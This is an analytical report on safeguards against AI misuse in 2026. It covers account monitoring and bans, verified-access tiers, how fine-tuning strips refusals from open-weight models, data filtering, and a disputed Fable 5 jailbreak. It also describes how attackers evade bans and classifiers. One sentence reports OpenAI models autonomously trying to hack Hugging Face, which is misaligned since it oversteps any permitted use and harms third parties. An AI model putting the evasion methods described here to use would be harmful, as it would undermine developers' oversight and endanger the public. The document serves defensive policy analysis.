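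In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which left out the classifiers around the model, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for Sol. If each try were independent, an attacker would need about six times as many tries against Astra as against Sol for the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer tries, while the classifiers would increase the number.

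## Account monitoring, bans and verified access

A classifier scores a user's 500th jailbreak attempt the same way as the first, but a service that keeps records can also consider the earlier attempts. Developers use such records to restrict or ban users. They also verify who some users are before giving them access to abilities that the public doesn't get.

### From a flag to a ban

Account monitoring usually starts with an automated flag. A classifier may block an exchange or only mark it for later, and either way the flag goes on the account's record. In the simple version Clifford describes, the service labels a user as high-risk after a filter repeatedly blocks their requests. It may then warn the user, temporarily reduce their access, or ban them.

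More serious cases go to human investigators. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's leads come from its detection tools, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts and pass their findings to the people who build the safeguards.

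Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against an organised group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company searches metadata for signs that accounts belong to the same network, then tries to trace the network to an organisation so that it can act against the whole group. The company can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

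Companies also pass leads to each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to victims of romance, investment and gambling scams. OpenAI started investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, one of the services the scammers used to contact people. OpenAI banned the accounts and sent further information to industry partners and the authorities.

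### Patterns across sessions

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed the aim. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. Anthropic found the project through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development.

In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier lists, which look like routine office work. The manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A filter that checked only the price enquiries would have had no grounds to block them.

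A business can be fraudulent even when the content of its conversations is harmless. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks, at least 25,000 users talked to these personas, believing they were human. Each exchange the model received looked like ordinary role-play, because the payments and the deception took place outside it.

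Monitoring also makes failed attempts more expensive. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has a 0.1% chance of success, and the service bans an account after 20 blocked attempts. An account then has about a 2% chance of succeeding before the ban, so an attacker will need about 50 accounts on average. If each account costs $20 to set up, the bans add $1,000 to the $50 that the attempts would cost at five cents each. But if the attacker can buy accounts for a dollar, the bans add only $50. Much of the value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account.

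The main drawback of monitoring is delay. Anthropic banned the group in Yemen only after the group had test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was using Claude to find out why.

### What the 2026 threat reports found

The largest of the year's reports, published by Anthropic in September, covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes selected cases in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here meaning training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission). The cases include six on weapons, five on biology, and distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributes to seven Chinese AI developers.

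Some of these users had already made substantial progress. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Someone who was probably a consultant to Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped him from developing the platform with Claude, but it did not stop the platform itself, which runs on local models.

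The biology cases are harder to judge. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on bird flu, but classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to two weak ones, and Anthropic considers the help mainly clerical. In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, so the classifiers did not block it. Anthropic does not claim any of these scientists intended harm.

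Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives a better idea of what more typical attackers do. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The share of users the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The increase is probably real, but the sample contains only cases with enough detail for a full assessment, so better investigation of serious cases could also have raised the share.

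OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between early 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The influence operations it reported in 2026 achieved much less than the worst cyber operations reported by Anthropic. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that posed as ordinary people and wrote posts about electricity prices and tariffs. Most of the posts received little or no response. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but helped with much of the rest of the work.

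Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, combines observations of Google's own assistant, Gemini, with research and with its security firm Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. That month, Google also announced the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. A February report from Google (2026) described people using AI to gather information, write phishing messages and develop malware.

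The table shows how some of these cases came to light.

| Case | How investigators found it | How far the users had got |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons group in Yemen | Internal search for weapons work | One test flight, apparently failed |
| Platform reselling Claude to virologists | A biology request that a classifier had blocked | Dozens of researchers as customers |
| Scam network in Cambodia | A lead from WhatsApp | Possibly hundreds of targets |
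| Zero-day exploit developed with AI | Google's own threat research | Ready for a planned mass attack, which Google may have prevented |

All of this evidence leaves out the cases that nobody detected, so a company that missed nine tenths of the misuse on its service could publish much the same report as one that missed almost none. The lead from WhatsApp shows that an investigation can start with outside information rather than the company's own monitoring.

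The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that only one of its cases, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos models. The finding fits the test results for Fable 5's safeguards, and employees of one Chinese developer switched to other models because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months the report covers. Successful misuse of a well-defended model is also likely to be harder to detect, because the user has already got past some of the systems that would flag it.

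### When should a company call the police?

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged the ChatGPT account of a young user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose chats described gun violence. The company banned the account. Fortune (2026) reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, but OpenAI decided against it. On 10 February 2026, eight people died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and police named the account's owner as the suspect.

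According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*, the user evaded the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the user's name.

OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The law firm Edelson, which has criticised the company's handling of the Tumbler Ridge case, quotes this rule in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson also reports that OpenAI defended a high threshold by arguing that referring users too often could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced.

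A low threshold for reporting users to the police would send officers mostly to people who were never dangerous, because many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or in despair, and very few of them go on to attack anyone. It might also stop some users from talking about violent thoughts to a system that could have encouraged them to get help.

The argument for a lower threshold is that a company sees only the chats, while the police may know about earlier incidents or access to weapons. A ban also does nothing to reduce the danger, and it can make matters worse because the company can no longer see what the person is planning unless it finds their next account.

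The weakest part of the old rule seems to be the requirement that a threat be imminent. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so even a correct reading of the user's intentions in June might not have shown an imminent threat. A rule that put more weight on whether a threat was credible would be more likely to catch such a case, but it would also lead to more mistaken referrals. Nobody can know whether calling the police in June would have prevented the shooting.

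Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said that under its revised policy it would have reported the shooter's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". He wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report, which would at least stop each company's staff from choosing their own.

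### Who gets verified access

Bans apply to users who have already done something suspicious, whereas tiered access requires users to provide evidence of trustworthiness in advance. That evidence can supply some of the context missing from the text of a security request.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals who want Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and log in with a physical security key. Applicants also go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations follow a separate process, in which OpenAI may ask about their security expertise and planned defensive work. It also considers how much an applicant could contribute to security more widely.

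The tiers unlock the following, as of late 2026.

| | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
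| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Some safeguards remain after approval. An administrator must enable Daybreak for chosen staff or projects, and it applies only to requests for which it is switched on. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access.

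In June 2026 Anthropic adopted a simpler division, giving selected organisations access to Mythos 5 and everyone else Fable 5, which blocks most professional security work. That month it was also extending Project Glasswing, its cyber defence partnership, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

A few hundred organisations are easier to vet and watch than a large number of individuals, so Anthropic's arrangement probably gives attackers fewer accounts to steal or obtain by fraud. But it left independent testers and small firms with a public model that refused much of their work. OpenAI's lower tier includes these users, but they get fewer refusals only on models below the company's best. Both companies give access to their models' strongest cyber abilities through organisations rather than to individuals.

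A company that knows who its users are can also respond to a problem more precisely. When the US government barred non-citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* explains. With verified accounts, it could have kept the models available to at least some users.

Even a user who passes such checks may be an attacker. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, he could have shown a reviewer a record of paid security work. In another case, two of the hackers were computer science students, one of whom had interned at a security company. OpenAI does not promise in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks will prevent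 all misuse.

Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities, because classifiers can't detect intent in dual-use work. But the researcher planning bird flu experiments apparently worked at a credible institution. Someone would still have to decide whether the research itself was acceptable, because an identity check can't establish that.

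### New, shared and stolen accounts

All these measures assume that an account represents one person or organisation, and much of the misuse in the 2026 reports depended on violating that assumption.

The simplest way to evade a ban is to open another account. After Anthropic banned the platform that resold Claude to virologists, its operator was back within days, and within weeks he was using subscriptions under new identities. According to Anthropic, the Chinese technology company Alibaba ran its distillation campaign through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first.

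Developers respond by linking accounts that share infrastructure and by requiring identification when activity looks suspicious. This makes accounts harder to obtain, but identity checks can also fail. One criminal group described in Anthropic's report had automated the process of passing identity checks at other companies, and it also captured sessions that real people had verified.

Shared accounts cause a different problem, because their records mix the activity of several people. The grant application on poxviruses came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. A monitor may recognise such an account as a reseller's, but it can't easily separate one customer's project from everyone else's messages. Banning the account cuts off all the customers, including any who were doing nothing wrong.

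Stolen credentials are worse still, because the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name and a ban punishes that customer first. Many companies connect their own software to a model with an API key, a code used to identify the account and bill it. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign on stolen keys and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. Security Affairs' *Google* describes a black market in such keys.

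For its most sensitive access, OpenAI makes credentials harder to use elsewhere. The physical key that Blue members need holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device, and OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. These are strong protections against someone who buys a leaked key on a forum. They help less if the thief is already inside the customer's network, as several of the hackers in Anthropic's report were.

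Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer stores none of their prompts or replies. A classifier can still block a message as it passes through, but nobody can later search the conversations for patterns. The virologists' platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its customers kept reaching Claude through it after the ban.

Developers could refuse zero retention to everyone, but hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want it. OpenAI instead treats it as separate from trusted access, so approval for Daybreak doesn't include it. Customers with both zero retention and GPT-6 Cyber must set up an extra arrangement called Private Safety Processing. That seems a reasonable compromise for a small number of vetted organisations, though it doesn't address resellers who use ordinary models through a zero-retention partner.

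A banned user can go to another company or to a model that nobody monitors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models for different parts of their work. The virologists' platform did this automatically, sending more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Companies can warn each other about such users, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

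### Privacy and exclusion

Monitoring requires the company to keep conversations and sometimes read them. People tell assistants about their health, work and relationships. Stored conversations can leak, and investigators can misunderstand them.

Such searches can involve innocent people. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science. The company's investigations have also reached people who never chose to use Claude. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. One of these customers, an engineer at a state-owned company, exposed internal code and working passwords to a foreign business as a result.

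In response to the privacy objection, Clifford argues that companies can study general patterns of misuse without staff reading individuals' data. This is enough to measure trends and improve filters, but someone has to read the messages to judge a disputed ban or a report to the police fairly. Anthropic argues that what it learns can give governments early warning of dangerous research. It may be right, but the same ability would also help a government watch dissidents, so limits are still needed on who may search the records and why.

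Keeping data only briefly and restricting staff access would reduce these risks but make investigations harder, particularly when a user spreads a project over many months.

Verified access also creates problems for legitimate researchers. Daybreak is not available in every country, and people under 18 can't join. If an applicant fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. A technical fault in the verification process also led OpenAI to remove access from some individual Blue members. The company apologised, but those members had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

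A security researcher who loses access to Daybreak in the middle of a project has a real problem, because the ordinary models, which remain available, may refuse the work. OpenAI can fairly reply that explaining its checks in detail would help impostors pass them. An appeal to a human reviewer who could correct obvious mistakes would reduce the disruption without revealing how the checks work.

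## Weaker and downloadable models

If one company refuses or bans a user, they can try another company's assistant, or download a model and run it on their own computer. This limits how much harm any one developer can prevent, because its safeguards matter only for tasks that need its model.

### What one developer's safeguard withholds

For a given task, let G be what the guarded model could do with its safeguards off, and let F be the most that a user can get from any available model without a jailbreak. The safeguard withholds

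G − F

or nothing, if F is at least as large as G.

Measuring G requires testing the guarded model with its safeguards off. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this in July 2026 to compare leading US models with Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests. One is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the other, ExploitBench, the model must turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working exploits. The table also includes GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for cyber work.

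| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws fully exploited, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting this work, and that Moonshot later released the weights. Its results therefore count towards F. When GLM-5.2 was the best open model, safeguards on the US models withheld an average of 17.5 steps of the network attack. Kimi K3 cut that by about a third, to 11.5, although nobody had weakened the US safeguards. It made no difference for full exploits, because neither open model managed one.

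Averages understate what a user could achieve by trying repeatedly. Kimi K3 completed the full network attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If runs were independent, ten runs with Kimi K3 would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one complete attack. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and on a real network the failed runs might well alert someone.

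Someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 to get help that GLM-5.2 provides without a jailbreak has gained almost nothing. This is a reason to grade a jailbreak's severity partly by the capability it adds beyond what other available models provide.

### Which safeguards survive a download

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so every request passes through whatever checks the developer has put there. Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls the software around it and can leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs. No company receives the conversations, so none can review them or ban the user. If a weakness turns up later, the developer can't fix or recall the copies already downloaded.

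The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that Z.ai, the developer of GLM, can protect the version it hosts but not the copies that other people run. A business can add its own protection, for example with Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French developer Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. This helps a bank keep its assistant within those rules, but a criminal with a private copy won't install it.

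Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but further training can undo it. It mostly changes whether the model expresses its knowledge, which remains in the model. Qi and colleagues found that much of this change affects only the first few words of a reply, so there may be little to reverse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can consistently undo existing protections of this kind within a few hundred training steps, each a small update to the parameters. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of that work, concludes in a plain-language account of the same title that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

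The protection can also disappear by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a stronger method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company could remove a safeguard the same way by training a model on its own documents.

Many attackers won't need to retrain a model. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro's cyber abilities, it occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot study in which almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help to prompts about preparing terrorist activity, with the guardrails still in place. According to the paper, those guardrails can probably be removed from every open-weight model.

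AISI's estimate that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones comes from the published summary of Davies's December 2025 talk. The figure is not in the transcript, where Davies said only that there had been "much, much less progress" on models whose weights attackers can change. The summary doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. If it refers to expert time, an open model would take, for example, 20 minutes to break, compared with five hours for a closed one. A single ratio is also a poor guide because the time needed to break closed models varies so much between developers and subjects.

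### How far behind open models are

If open models have few working safeguards, their lower capability is the public's main protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the capability gap in months. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular security skill, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

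The upper figure is less certain because AISI had fewer long simulations than short tasks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. The open models were also much cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so someone using the weaker models can afford many more attempts.

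*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. The lag may be shorter for general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

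A shorter lag need not mean a smaller difference in ability, because closed models have also been improving faster. AISI measures ability by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. If that length doubles every d months and open models are L months behind, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that d is 4.7 months. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the factor is 1.8 to 2.8. AISI's November 2025 estimate for d was 8 months, and with the older lag of 6 to 10 months the factor is 1.7 to 2.4. So the difference in ability may have stayed the same or even grown while the lag shrank. The comparison is rough because AISI revised its estimate of the trend and did not measure two separate periods.

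### What a few months buy defenders

AISI calls the lag preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

Suppose a closed model finds a serious flaw in widely used hospital software in the month the model is released. The software's maker issues a fix two months later, and one hospital installs it three months after that. The hospital is safe if an open model able to exploit the flaw arrives after seven months, but exposed for a month if it arrives after four. The delay between the closed and open models therefore helps most where organisations install fixes quickly, and least where they have old equipment or no security staff.

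The delay before downloadable models catch up helps only if defenders can use the closed model's abilities in the meantime. Programmes such as Daybreak and Project Glasswing exist partly to give them that access. When a safeguard makes the model refuse to help a small company check its own code, that company loses some of its time to prepare. Preparation is harder in biology because few defences against a new pathogen are ready within seven months, while a software maker can distribute a repair overnight.

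The lag may change. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed in April 2026.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the only major safeguard that should still work after a model is downloaded, because further training has no hidden knowledge to uncover. Filtering also lowers G, so a jailbreak of a filtered closed model would yield less.

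O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the available text and others after removing documents about dual-use biology. Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for a list of suspicious terms and clears more than 90% of documents. The rest go to a small classifier, which selects the ones to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

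The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer was right on 46% of the original questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

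The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Ordinary further training did not restore the knowledge either.

A similar experiment at Anthropic had a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This cut the model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third and left its useful abilities intact.

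A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. Filtered models did well on the questions when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer. They point out that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood testers who both retrained a model and supplied the text. The developer of a closed service could make use of this limitation by keeping sensitive reference material in a separate database and connecting it only for verified users. The team also trained models on false information about the subject, but this did not improve on filtering alone.

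Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for ten thousand steps would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, and they add that some attackers may lack the skill.

*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, a study carried out largely at AISI and published in October 2026, concerns models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and some have cited filtering of the training data as a justification, according to the paper. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data.

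Filtering mainly affected predictions about viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Without filtering, moving from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions about mutations in both viral and other proteins. The filtered models got only 36% of that improvement for viral proteins, but 99% for the others. Further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 even on the largest model.

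The cost of recovery rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. Between the models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the two largest tested, it grew roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, undoing the filter on a model 100 times as large would cost about $8,000, which would deter a curious individual but not an organised group. Nobody has tested this at that scale. The researchers also trained each model only once, used a single design, and measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

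Other work also finds that filtering is fragile in biological models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) reports that models can quickly recover the excluded knowledge in some cases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them, and warns that AI coding agents can help people remove safeguards.

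More encouragingly, the filtered protein models did not work out the missing virus families from the ones they had seen, so restricting access to a small amount of sensitive data could make filtering last longer. This would work only for data that isn't already public, and most of the relevant protein data is. Restricting the models instead may also get harder. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate withheld tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding the original tools offers less protection.

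### Openness, delay and friction

The risks of open models must be weighed against their uses. A hospital or government office can run one privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that a supplier will change or withdraw it. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Open models also put downward pressure on prices. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

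Defenders also use downloadable models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, OpenAI models autonomously tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the attack. A security team has good reason to use open-weight models if its requests keep triggering a closed model's classifiers.

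Critics of strict safeguards can also argue that a closed assistant that refuses too much may drive users to a model that nobody monitors. Honest users would then lose quality or convenience, and the company could no longer monitor the dangerous ones.

This argument is strongest when F is close to G and switching is easy. If a model refuses 1,000 people with harmful aims, the safeguard prevents nothing if they all switch to an equally capable model, but it prevents a great deal if 700 give up and the other 300 settle for a model that fails more often. The share who give up is hard to measure because a developer can't follow users who leave. Most people who posted jailbreaks in 2023 did so only once, which suggests that a small obstacle stops many casual users. Such an obstacle is much less effective against an organised group, which can hire someone to set up a model.

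Safeguards on closed models also create the delay that defenders depend on. Without these safeguards, F would rise to the level of the best closed model the day that model was released, and defenders would have no time to prepare. This is a good reason to guard abilities that open models lack, but a weak reason to block routine work they already do well. Anthropic was trying to make roughly this distinction when it wanted Fable 5 to look for software flaws that other available models could also find.

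Releasing an open model weaker than those already available adds little risk, but releasing one that is clearly more capable permanently raises F for everyone. A closed developer can relax rules that were too cautious, as Anthropic did with biology, but an open developer can't tighten its rules on copies it no longer controls. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

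A developer can still release a model in stages, first offering it only as a hosted service while outsiders test it and defenders prepare. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of the model on 23 July.

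## Finding, grading and reporting jailbreaks, and what the law requires

Claude Fable 5 runs only on servers that Anthropic and its partners control, so Anthropic could change or withdraw it after release. In June 2026 Anthropic did both within three weeks because of one reported jailbreak. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no agreed scale for rating it.

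### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner and large investor, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to CNAS, the reports that reached officials also mentioned researchers at several other companies.

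On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, the order required Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. CNAS notes that the US had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

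Export controls were poorly suited to the problem, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. As written, the order would have let the American keep his access but cut off a hospital in Lyon that used the model lawfully. It also covered any non-citizens at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, over 100 of them according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier that blocks the reported technique but interrupts ordinary coding more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and prompt notice of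 significant jailbreaks.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

The administration said it acted on national security grounds because hostile actors might jailbreak the models and use them in attacks. It called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

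Anthropic at first described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing Amazon's report with the government, it published a stronger defence, saying that many of the weaker models it had given the same work, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Haiku 4.5, the smallest, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing they couldn't have got from a freely available model.

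This is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence of what others could have produced with the same technique. Officials may have worried that a method that worked for easy flaws would also work for hard ones, on a model with underlying Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic answers that the technique reached only its safety margin and exposed none of those abilities. The comparison also depends on how Anthropic set up the test for the weaker models, which the company does not describe. Finding a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program.

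Outsiders could check very little of this. On 26 June, two weeks into the suspension, CNAS could only set the two descriptions side by side and call the severity contested. In a later post, Anthropic named the models it tested but not the flaws or the prompts. There are good reasons not to publish a working jailbreak, but without those details outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The only outside test Anthropic cites came from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, the department that issued the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department had to take the model away from foreign users, unless the department was worried about something neither side has made public.

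Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for models that the government might switch off would have hurt the sale.

Outside specialists mostly declined to take sides on the severity. CNAS argues that jailbreaks are a permanent and unsurprising feature of machine learning, and that the government's real failure was having no process for assessing this one's severity. AISI's testers had a jailbreak of Fable 5 working on single questions within hours, which supports CNAS's first point and suggests that the bypass by Amazon's researchers was not remarkable in itself. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*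 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) still called it an "alleged" narrow jailbreak in August. The published evidence better supports Anthropic's version, mainly because the administration published so little.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Software security has had a common scale for two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10 so that companies can decide which to fix first. AI had no comparable scale that developers and governments both used. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

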